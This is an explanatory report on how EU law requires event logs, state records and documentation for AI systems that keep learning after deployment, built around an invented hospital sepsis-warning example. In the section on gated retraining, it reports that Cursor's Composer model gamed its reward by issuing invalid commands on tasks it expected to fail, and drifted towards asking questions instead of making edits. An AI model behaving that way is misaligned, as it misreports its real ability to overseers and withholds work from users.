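# Record-keeping rules for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

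## How AI systems change after deployment, and what records are for

Record-keeping rules for AI require the companies that build certain AI systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep information that lets someone else later work out what a system did and why. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, sets such rules for high-risk AI systems, the classes of system subject to its main safety duties. Medical device law adds its own record-keeping requirements. According to Recital 71 of the Act, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, the purpose is to let people trace a system's behaviour, check that it complies with the law and monitor it in use.

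Rules of this kind suit products that do not change after sale, but some AI systems retrain on new data, store notes about their users or adapt to a particular site. The system that an inspector examines in June may therefore differ from the one that produced a decision in March.

### Locked models and adaptive systems

The core of an AI system is a model, a piece of mathematics that turns input data into a prediction. Its behaviour depends on its weights, adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them, that determine how much each feature of the input counts towards the output. Training sets those numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use a spam filter as an example. People label a collection of emails as "spam" or "not spam". A training program runs the emails through the model, compares each output with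 the label, and adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. Inference comes afterwards, when the model uses those weights to sort a new email, and does not by itself change them. The Act uses "infer" more broadly, to include the building phase.

A locked model stays fixed until its maker releases a new version. According to the glossary of the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, such a model gives the same output each time it receives the same input. An adaptive system's behaviour can change after deployment because of what it encounters in use, and the same input may then produce a different result, according to the Commission's guidelines. The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In the guidelines, which are not binding, the Commission reads "may" to mean that adaptiveness is optional, so locked models fall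 under the Act too.

The FDA distinguished locked from adaptive algorithms in a 2019 discussion paper, but medical practice has moved slowly since. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,500 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or authorised by June 2026, and note that devices on the market generally stay locked.

### A sepsis warning system in four hospitals

In an invented example, a company sells four hospitals a system that warns of sepsis, the organ damage that an infection can cause. The software uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff if the score is 50 or above. Every week the company retrains each hospital's copy on that hospital's data, which produces 208 versions a year (4 × 52). Each copy scores 1,000 patients a day, once each, so the four copies produce 1.46 million scores a year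 (4 × 1,000 × 365).

*Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines the parties' roles. The company is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Each hospital is a deployer because it uses the system professionally.

Much of this set-up has a real counterpart. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a sepsis model made by the software company Epic and in use at 731 US hospitals by August 2025, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At all four health systems in the study, the model was fine-tuned (trained further) on local historical data before it went live. It produced a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, so the invented figure of one score a day is low. The weekly retraining is speculative, though computing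 power would not prevent it. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report that fully retraining their hospital model takes about five minutes on four high-end processors, in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. They also found that monthly retraining did about as well as weekly.

Suppose that in early March a woman arrives at the first hospital with a mild fever, a fast pulse and a slightly abnormal blood test. That week's version of the system gives her a score of 41, which it classifies as no sepsis. In June an engineer runs the same data through the current version and gets 57, which it classifies as sepsis. The system's interpretation of her data has changed. An interpretation here means the category, score or action that a system assigns to a given input or under a given rule.

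The June interpretation may be the better one, since the model has had three more months of cases. It may also be worse, if something odd got into the data in April. The two scores alone cannot settle that. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, give a name to the situation in which even expert users cannot say why a new version treats the same input differently: update opacity. One of the causes they list is simply that nobody kept the information. (Over a fixed set of cases, the share that get a different output from the new version is the flip rate.)

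Sites can also interpret the same score differently on the same day. Wong and colleagues calculated the score at which the Epic model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each health system. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Georgia. With those cut-offs, a score of 30 would raise an alert at the first two sites but not at the others. A record of the score is therefore nearly useless without the site and its threshold.

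### Five reasons why outputs change

In gated retraining, the developer trains the model further on data from use and releases a new version only if it passes set tests. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this with its programming model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that such models process) from users' sessions and converts users' reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights to earn more reward, runs the new version against its test suites, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five versions a day.

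The same post describes two problems that arose in training. Cursor at first threw away training examples in which the model, Composer, had issued an invalid command. Because these commands were never penalised, Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, it increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the rate of edits fell. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which suggests that the tests before release had not been enough to prevent it.

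A medical gate would need more outcomes than pass and fail. In AEGIS, a research framework, Afdideh and colleagues ran eleven successive versions of a sepsis model through a gate with four outcomes: approve, approve conditionally, send to clinical review, or reject. One version caught 70.2% of sepsis cases, compared with 72.3% for the reference version. The drop of 2.1 percentage points exceeded the permitted 1.5, so the gate sent the version to clinical review. The team manipulated the data in several later rounds to provoke each outcome, so the experiment shows that the gate's logic works but gives little evidence of how often real retraining goes wrong.

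Unattended updates go live without a person approving that particular change. The purest case is online learning, in which a model adjusts its weights continuously as cases come in. Even a gate before release does not guarantee that a person reviews the change, since an automatic test suite can approve a new version. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person signs off each Composer version. Cursor's older model Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, is updated even faster. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that rolling out a version and gathering the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Their post mentions neither a test suite nor a sign-off.

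New versions follow each other quickly because the training method behind Tab works properly only on data produced by the current version, so each version has to go out to users before the next training step can begin. The post also gives a simplified version of the reward, in which a suggestion earns 0.75 points if the user accepts it and loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, while staying silent earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion exactly when *p* is above 25%. Changing the two reward numbers can change the response to the same half-written line of code some hours later. Anyone who wants to explain that response afterwards therefore needs the reward rule as well as the weights.

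Stored memory can change an AI system's outputs even when its weights stay the same. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, keeps notes on each user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that reviews past conversations and rewrites these notes. After a trip, for example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went. The same request for a late take-away then brings up restaurants near home. OpenAI explains on a help page that ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, so the model can work from text that the user never typed in that chat. A log that records only what the user typed would not explain why the same question got two different answers.

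Outputs also change when someone replaces a component that came from outside the company. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from another company, Moonshot. Cursor can keep its own copy, so it decides when to switch models. A firm that rents a model over the internet has less control and may find that the supplier has replaced it. Updated documents can change outputs too. If the sepsis system looked up each hospital's treatment guideline before recommending an action, a new edition of the guideline would immediately change the recommendation.

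Finally, locking a model keeps its interpretations fixed, but they can become wrong as the world changes. Engineers call a shift in the incoming data "data drift". Williams and colleagues replayed five years of emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia through a model that predicts which children will need a bed. They left one copy unchanged and retrained others at various intervals. The unchanged copy's average error grew from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, while the copy retrained weekly was off by 1.8 in 2024. This was a simulation in a single hospital, and predicting bed demand is different from predicting sepsis, but the results clearly support retraining.

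Of the five kinds of change, gated retraining and unattended updates are plainly learning. Stored memory is less obvious. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) names updates of weights from deployment data, fine-tuning on user interactions and online learning as candidates for a "substantial modification", a change that can oblige the provider to have the system assessed again. The Act's own wording is looser. *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online text, describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and a memory that rewrites itself from past conversations seems to fit that description. Replacing a component is not learning by the deployed system, even if the supplier trained the new part on data from somebody else's users. Data drift is not learning either, and an engineer can confirm that the system is unchanged by rerunning an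 old case and getting the old output.

### Four kinds of record

To run that check, the engineer needs the old case, the old output and a way to tell which system produced it. No single document holds all of this. Four kinds of record serve different purposes, and the example of the patient from March shows how they differ.

| Record | Question | What it would hold for the March patient |
|---|---|---|
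| Event log | What happened? | The time, a reference to her data, the version number, the score of 41, the absence of an alert |
| State record | What was the system at that moment? | That week's weights, the alert threshold and other settings, any stored memory, references to the training data |
| Technical documentation | Why did the provider judge the system compliant? | The system's purpose and limits, the test results, the retraining procedure |
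| Monitoring report | How is the system doing? | The share of sepsis cases it caught at her hospital that quarter, and the trend |

The event log is automatic and time-stamped, and it grows with every score, while the state record grows with every version. The four hospitals would produce 1.46 million log entries and 208 sets of weights a year. An investigator needs the log to establish that the patient's March score was 41 and to identify which saved version produced it. The investigator then needs the state record to run that version again and see what would have pushed the score over 50.

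Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for some products but needs a notified body, an independent organisation designated by the authorities, for others. Technical documentation supports this assessment, and under Recital 71, the provider should keep it up to date throughout the system's life. If the system learns, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the provider also has to document whether learning changes the behaviour of the deployed copy and how human oversight affects that learning. This documentation would not show what happened to a particular patient on a particular afternoon.

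Monitoring reports give averages, which are useful for tracking overall performance but can hide individual failures. A quarterly report could accurately show the system catching more sepsis than ever at the first hospital, but that would not help the woman whose sepsis it missed.

Recital 71 explicitly names two of the four, technical documentation and automatic logs, and ties both to the monitoring of systems on the market. It does not mention saved copies of the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) similarly finds that, although the Act's logging duty increases the evidence an investigator can expect to find, the Act does not yet define a way to attest which version of a model was running. This gap is tolerable with a locked model, because there are few versions to confuse. In the sepsis example, however, an investigator who guesses the wrong week will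 test the wrong version of the system.

Keeping a record is also different from showing it to people. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every change would overwhelm them, and a nurse on a night shift has no use for 52 update notices a year. But an investigator may need records of all 52 updates, and may have to collect them from several places, because the scores are produced at four hospitals while the weights come from the company that trains them.

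## Establishing which duties apply, to whom and from when

The AI Act applies most of its record-keeping duties to high-risk systems and divides them between the provider and the deployer. Before designing an event log, the sepsis company has to work out whether its software is an AI system under the Act, whether it is high-risk, who counts as its provider and when the duties start. The last two answers can change after the sale if the system keeps learning.

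### From software to high-risk system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The sepsis software meets that definition whether the company locks it or retrains it every week. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the territorial rule in Article 2. The Act binds providers that sell in the EU wherever they have their offices, deployers in the EU, and parties elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. It therefore covers a vendor in Boston with a customer in Lyon. It does not cover systems that serve only military purposes or scientific research.

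A system can be high-risk by either of two routes. The product route is based on Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. It covers a system that is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. The sepsis software almost certainly qualifies, because the Medical Devices Regulation is on the list and places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in classes that require assessment by such a body, known as a notified body.

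A system can count as high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A provider may still conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a system that only does preparatory work for somebody else's assessment. The provider must document the reasons for its conclusion before sale, and an authority can ask for the document and disagree with it.

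An AI system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and Article 3(12) ties that purpose to the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Retraining changes none of these, so a system does not enter or leave the high-risk class merely because its weights have changed. Human involvement has no effect on classification either, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's reading of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Sepsis software therefore stays high-risk even if a nurse checks every alert. The intended-purpose test is harder to apply to AI agents. Schnurr describes general-purpose assistants with access to an organisation's systems that might start contributing to a high-risk task, such as recruitment, although no operator decided to use them for it.

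A hospital that wrote its own sepsis software and used it on its wards would be both provider and deployer, because supplying a system for one's own use also counts as putting it into service.

### The record duties

| Record or duty | Who | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation showing that the system meets the requirements | Provider | 11 and Annex IV |
| A system that records events automatically | Provider | 12 |
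| Written quality management procedures | Provider | 17 |
| Keeping the documentation available to authorities | Provider | 18 |
| Keeping the event logs under its control | Provider | 19 |
| Keeping the event logs under its control | Deployer | 26 |
| Written agreement on information and technical access | Provider and supplier | 25(4) |
| Assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | Some deployers | 27 |
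| Post-market monitoring plan, and the data it calls for | Provider | 72 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Provider | 73 |
| Reasons for treating a listed use as not high-risk | Provider | 6(4) |

Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which include the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, the development process, the training data, the test results, the arrangements for human oversight and the monitoring plan. The documentation must also contain a detailed description of any pre-determined changes and a description of the relevant changes that the provider makes over the system's life.

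The Act does not define "relevant" here. The company produces 208 new sets of weights a year, so describing each at length would be impractical. A workable reading is that the file describes the retraining procedure once and then lists each version with its test results, but this is an interpretation, and an authority might want more. Under the amended Article 11, smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept.

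### Why the dates moved

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

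As a medical device, the sepsis software would normally fall under the August 2028 date. But Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, and a score that orders the queue in an emergency department might count as triage. For systems covered both as medical devices and under Annex III, the amended Article 43(3) requires the conformity assessment to follow the medical device procedure. It does not specify which start date applies, so a cautious company would plan for December 2027.

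The main reason for the delay was missing standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification from the European standards bodies, its system is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Legislators also blamed the slow creation of national authorities, according to Recital 40 of the regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

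More time does not by itself improve the rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels merely bought itself time and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Raposo's underlying complaint is overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Someone who worries that the Act demands too little of systems that learn could also call the changes cosmetic, since the amendments changed neither the logging duty in Article 12 nor the definition of substantial modification.

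Calling the changes "cosmetic" is a little harsh, because the Commission's AI Office gained the power to order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents. This power covers chatbots whose makers also built the underlying model, but not medical devices. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to use it.

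General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have a separate timetable, which the postponement did not change. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of such a model to keep technical documentation on its training and testing, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, a provider that updates a model needs separate documentation if the result is a distinct new model, but updates the existing file if it is a new version of the old one. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

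### Medical devices under two regimes

The Medical Devices Regulation already requires the sepsis company to keep technical documentation, run a quality system and monitor its product after sale. From August 2028 the AI Act adds its own duties. In 2026 legislators moved machinery to a mostly separate regime but kept medical devices under both laws.

The industry had lobbied against this. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), published on the morning of the political agreement, argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements, and that a second layer adds paperwork without making anyone safer and may slow patients' access to new technology. The trade association wanted legislators to put any AI requirements into device law itself. The European Parliament supported that, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on parallel requirements and won. The association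 now hopes to secure the change in the revision of the device regulations.

The case for keeping both the AI Act and device law is that AI poses specific risks. Recital 37 of the amending regulation lists bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, and it describes the Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. The two laws also share procedures. A company may build the AI risk assessment into its existing risk and quality systems. It draws up one set of technical documentation for both laws, and the assessment under device law also covers the AI requirements.

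MedTech Europe has a point about technical documentation and quality management, where the overlap is large. The objection is weaker for event logs, because device law imposes no general duty to build automatic logging into software. If the Act's logging duty fell away, the company might have no legal obligation to keep the record that connects the March patient's score of 41 to a version of the system.

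Article 2(13), added in 2026, offers a way to separate these cases. The Commission can limit specific AI Act duties for products under Annex I laws where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It must do so through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's technical documentation and logging duties, but not Article 26, which requires hospitals to keep the logs they control. Article 26 would have little effect, however, if the Commission removed the provider's duty to produce logs.

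### Older systems that keep learning

Under the amended Article 111(2), high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date come under the Act only if, from that date, they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Suppose the company first sells its sepsis software in 2027 and keeps retraining it every Monday. Does the first retraining after 2 August 2028 bring the software under the Act?

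According to the European Commission's *Recital 177*, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older systems, because they never had a conformity assessment under the AI Act. On a strict reading, every retraining that affects compliance, for instance by making the system less accurate for some group of patients, would count as a substantial modification, because there was no assessment in which the provider could have foreseen it. A more lenient reading would take the earlier assessment under medical device law as the baseline and would not count any retraining which that assessment covered.

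The lenient reading seems better. Article 111(2) refers to changes in design, and weekly retraining changes the weights but not the inputs, the training procedure or the purpose. Recital 128 of the Act also treats continued learning as compatible with the original assessment, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and had them assessed. Recital 39 of the amending regulation protects a whole "type and model", so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling others while the design stays the same. That protection would presumably cover a copy that a fifth hospital bought in 2029, even though the copy's weights would soon differ from those of the others.

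None of these passages deals with an older system that learns, so the answer is uncertain. The exemption probably survives retraining by a procedure that the company fixed before August 2028, but adding nurses' free-text notes as a new input probably ends it. Slow drift is harder to classify, because each hospital's copy would be retrained 104 times in two years and perhaps no single retraining would look significant. For systems that have been through an assessment, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Such checks would make sense here too, although Schnurr concedes that they would add to the compliance burden.

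The AI Act does not require event logs or technical documentation for an exempt system. But if an authority asks in 2030 whether the design has changed significantly since 2028, the company will need records from 2028 to answer convincingly. The company would therefore be wise to save the weights, the list of inputs, the training procedure and the test results just before the start date. If the system is meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Article 111(2) does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

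### When a hospital becomes the provider

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

In the sepsis example, the company retrains the software on data from the hospital's patients. The hospital has not made a modification, in the ordinary sense of "make", and so remains a deployer. The same should be true if the software adapts by itself on the hospital's server using a procedure the company built, although in that case nobody at either organisation makes the particular change.

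The hospital's position is less secure if its own data team starts the retraining. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a retailer's HR department regularly retrains a system for ranking job applicants on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind as the old, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. Schnurr considers this a grey area and recommends that routine changes should generally not count as substantial. This is sensible because the opposite rule would discourage hospitals from keeping their models current. It also suits large technology companies, and Schnurr's series, published by the think tank CERRE, received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others.

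A hospital may substantially modify a system without retraining it, for example by using the vendor's settings page to lower the alert threshold from 50 to 40. The March patient's score of 41 would then have raised an alert, but so would many scores from patients without sepsis. In Schnurr's recruitment example, lowering the shortlist cut-off also changes the risk, although the code and training data stay the same. Whether such a change is substantial depends largely on what the provider planned for in the original assessment. If that assessment covered a range of thresholds and retraining by hospital staff, a hospital that stays within those limits remains a deployer. A narrower assessment makes it more likely that a customer's change will count as substantial.

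A hospital that feeds in a new type of data on its own initiative, and thereby changes how accurate the system is, has probably become its provider. The same is probably true of a hospital that starts using the sepsis score to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, if the company had the system assessed only for warnings. The duties are far from clear when one system feeds into another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one vendor's surgical risk score sets the alert thresholds in another vendor's ward monitor. The first vendor recalibrates its score under a plan declared in advance, which is probably not a substantial modification. The monitor may then perform worse although nobody has changed it. Schnurr leaves open who should answer for that, and Article 25 gives little help because it deals with changes to a single system.

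If a hospital becomes the provider, the company stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", presumably meaning that hospital's copy and not the other three. The hospital is then responsible for the technical documentation and a new conformity assessment. The company has to cooperate, and since the 2026 amendments Article 25(2) has specified that this includes providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The list does not include saved weights from earlier versions, so an investigator looking into the March score would still have to get them from the company.

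The hospital may not notice that it has become responsible for the documentation, and the company may not find out either. Schnurr observes that the Act does not appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider. The company could go on updating its file for a copy that has since changed, while the hospital keeps no documentation.

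## Deciding whether the system may learn in use at all

The sepsis company could avoid much of this uncertainty by selling a locked model and replacing it every year or two. It could also keep its weekly retraining but put each new version through predefined tests before release, which would make every change a gated update. Or it could let the software adjust its own weights on the hospital's server as soon as a patient's outcome is known, with the updates going live unattended. The choice determines how much the company has to record, and some regulators prohibit some of these options.

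A locked model needs the fewest records. The company saves one state record per release, along with evidence that nobody has altered the installed copy. It also monitors the model's performance and whether incoming patients still resemble those in the training data. With gated updates, the company also has to record for every version a reference to the training data, the test results, the person or automatic rule that approved the release, and when each hospital switched over. It should keep records of rejected versions too, because they show whether the gate ever blocks a release.

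Unattended learning is much harder to document. If every scored patient triggers one small adjustment, the four copies pass through 1.46 million states a year instead of 208, and a release number no longer identifies a particular state. The company would need frequent snapshots of the weights and the exact sequence of cases between snapshots, so an engineer could replay the learning up to the moment in question.

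### The case for freezing

Test results describe a system reliably only while it stays the same. Regulators of drug manufacturing have drawn the strictest conclusion from this. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, published for comment a draft *Annex 22* to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. It deals with AI in "critical applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a model that accepts or rejects finished products. The draft covers only static models. Models that "continuously and automatically learn" during use should not be used in critical applications, and neither should models that can give different outputs for identical inputs, which excludes chatbots and similar systems.

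A manufacturer can still retrain a "static" model. Under the draft, it has to document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and then decide whether to test the model again. If it decides against a new test, it has to justify that fully. A factory could therefore release a retrained model as a gated update, but it would have to keep the test data and, where relevant, the physical objects it used for testing. The draft also calls for regular checks on performance and on drift in the input data, evidently because its drafters did not expect a frozen model to stay accurate by itself. It gives a change in lighting as an example of what might go wrong.

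The ban on dynamic models may not remain in the final annex. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, objected that the ban would restrict innovation and proposed allowing such models in critical uses after rigorous evaluation. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) scheduled a workshop for summer 2026, and the programme, *Good manufacturing practice*, includes questions for experts on how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how manufacturers should validate them. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, as the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari reports in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

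Makers of medical devices have mostly kept their models locked, even though learning in use isn't banned. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, traced 416 AI devices through 567 FDA approvals up to July 2023. The makers had updated 101 of them at least once, usually to add a capability they could advertise. FractureDetect, for instance, first covered wrists and later added ankles and elbows. Makers reported retraining only six devices on new data, and they went back to the FDA for a new approval for each, so none of the six was learning in use. The number of retrained models may be somewhat higher, because the makers of 22 devices reported changes without specifying them.

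Part of the reason was that a maker that wanted to change an approved model had to file a new submission, which took most of the work of the original one. The FDA has since introduced the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker lists future changes for approval in advance. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), the agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024. Even so, devices on the market generally stay locked, as Afdideh and colleagues note. Nobody seems to have counted the devices that learn in use, but they must be rare.

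### What happens to a frozen model

Wu and colleagues tested how well a model performs when its surroundings change, using software designed to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. They trained one model at each of three American institutions: Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington. They then tested each model on X-rays from the other two. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

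The Stanford model scored almost as well in Boston (0.830) as at its own site (0.851). The NIH model scored 0.848 at its own site but only 0.645 in Boston, not very far above guessing. Both models were frozen and had the same design, so a hospital in Boston could not have known from the design alone which one to trust.

The team then retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from a new site. This raised the NIH model's score in Boston from 0.645 to 0.883. The average gain across all six pairings of a model with a new site was 0.075, although the Stanford model gained only 0.012 at the NIH. But the retrained models lost an average of 0.176 at their original sites. The Boston model's score in Boston fell from 0.878 to 0.610 after retraining on NIH data.

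| Model and new site | New site, before → after retraining | Original site, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| NIH model, retrained for Boston | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |
| Boston model, retrained for NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| Stanford model, retrained for Boston | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |

These losses would be serious for a company that runs one model everywhere and retrains it on its newest customer's data. The sepsis company keeps a separate copy for each hospital, so retraining one copy cannot damage the others. It still has to prevent anyone from installing the second hospital's copy at the first, for example after a merger, and it must record which site each set of weights belongs to. The experiment probably also overstates the problem, since the team retrained only on X-rays from the new site. Developers commonly limit this kind of forgetting by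 mixing in some old cases.

The X-ray study compares places, but a hospital that freezes a model is usually more worried about changes over time. The bed-demand simulation by Williams and colleagues addresses this more directly. The unchanged copy's error roughly quadrupled over five years, and weekly retraining prevented the increase. Neither study followed patients, so neither shows how many people an outdated model harms.

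Bhandari describes a case from drug manufacturing that came closer to causing real damage. A client had built a tool that read reports of production problems and proposed a risk class for each. The tool had learned from a plant that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. It relied on words such as "sterile", which were missing from that site's reports, so it rated every problem there low or medium, including some that deserved a high rating. The quality team approved each rating because it looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site. Keeping the model unchanged would not have helped, and neither did having a person approve every output.

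Freezing a model therefore protects against bad updates but not against changes at a hospital, such as a new laboratory analyser or sicker patients. Regular retraining can also go wrong, as Cursor found when its programming model learned to issue invalid commands. Freezing a model is reasonable if someone measures its performance at every site and has the authority to withdraw it. For the sepsis company, gated retraining looks better, though perhaps not every week. If monthly retraining worked as well for sepsis as it did for bed demand, the company could test and store 48 versions a year instead of 208.

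### When a system's outputs become its training data

Retraining on hospital records carries its own risk because the software has influenced those records. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same readings, and 60 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The software gives each patient a score of 60, treated here for simplicity as a 60% risk. That is above the alert threshold of 50, so staff give antibiotics early, and 45 of the 60 never develop sepsis. The hospital's records now show 15 sepsis cases among the 100 patients.

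At the next retraining, the model learns from those records that such readings mean a risk of about 15%. The next 100 patients get a score of 15 and no alert, and 60 of them fall ill. Some weeks later, after the model has learned from these cases, the score rises again. Real retraining would mix old and new data, which would make the swings smaller, but the model would still underestimate the danger of these readings, and the underestimate would grow as the treatment improved.

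Article 15(4) of the AI Act addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the input for its future operations. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, its provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any remaining loop with suitable countermeasures. The Act leaves the choice of countermeasures open.

An ordinary gate would approve the worse model if the company took its test cases from the same recent records. Only 15 of the 100 patients count as sepsis cases in those records, so the version that gives them a score of 15 looks more accurate than the one that gave them 60. A fixed set of cases from before the software was introduced would expose the sudden drop in scores, although such a set becomes outdated as medicine changes.

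The more basic remedy is to record, for each patient, whether an alert went out, whether anyone saw it, and which treatment followed and when. With that information, statisticians can try to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Leaving treated patients out of the training data creates another bias, because staff tend to treat the patients who look sickest. The hospital holds most of this information and the company does the retraining, so their contract has to cover sharing it.

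The loop may also affect some groups of patients more than others, for instance if staff respond to alerts faster on some wards. To check this, a hospital may need sensitive data such as ethnicity. Article 4a, which legislators added in 2026 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), lets deployers process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The hospital has to record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias, so an investigator may later find the reasons for a correction but not the data behind it.

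Article 15(4) applies only to systems that continue to learn. A company that sells a locked model for three years and then trains its successor on the hospitals' records from those years runs into the same feedback loop, only more slowly. The paragraph does not clearly cover that case, so choosing a locked model could free the company from a legal duty even though the feedback loop remains.

### Machines that may change themselves within limits

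European Union law accepts unattended learning in one field, machinery. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and has special rules for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which might include a warehouse robot that gradually learns faster routes around the people who work there.

Before sale, the manufacturer must set the limits of the robot's safety functions in a risk assessment that covers foreseeable hazards from the way the robot is meant to evolve. After that, neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct it at all times. It may learn within these limits, and the regulation does not require a person to approve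 each change. For example, it may try a new route between two shelves, but it may not learn to pass people closer than the assessment allows.

Two record-keeping duties go with this freedom:

| What the machine must record | How long |
|---|---|
| Data on the safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems | One year after collection |
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |

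Both sets of records serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Because their retention periods differ, an inspector investigating an accident eighteen months later could still find out which software version was on the robot, but the record of its decisions that day might be gone.

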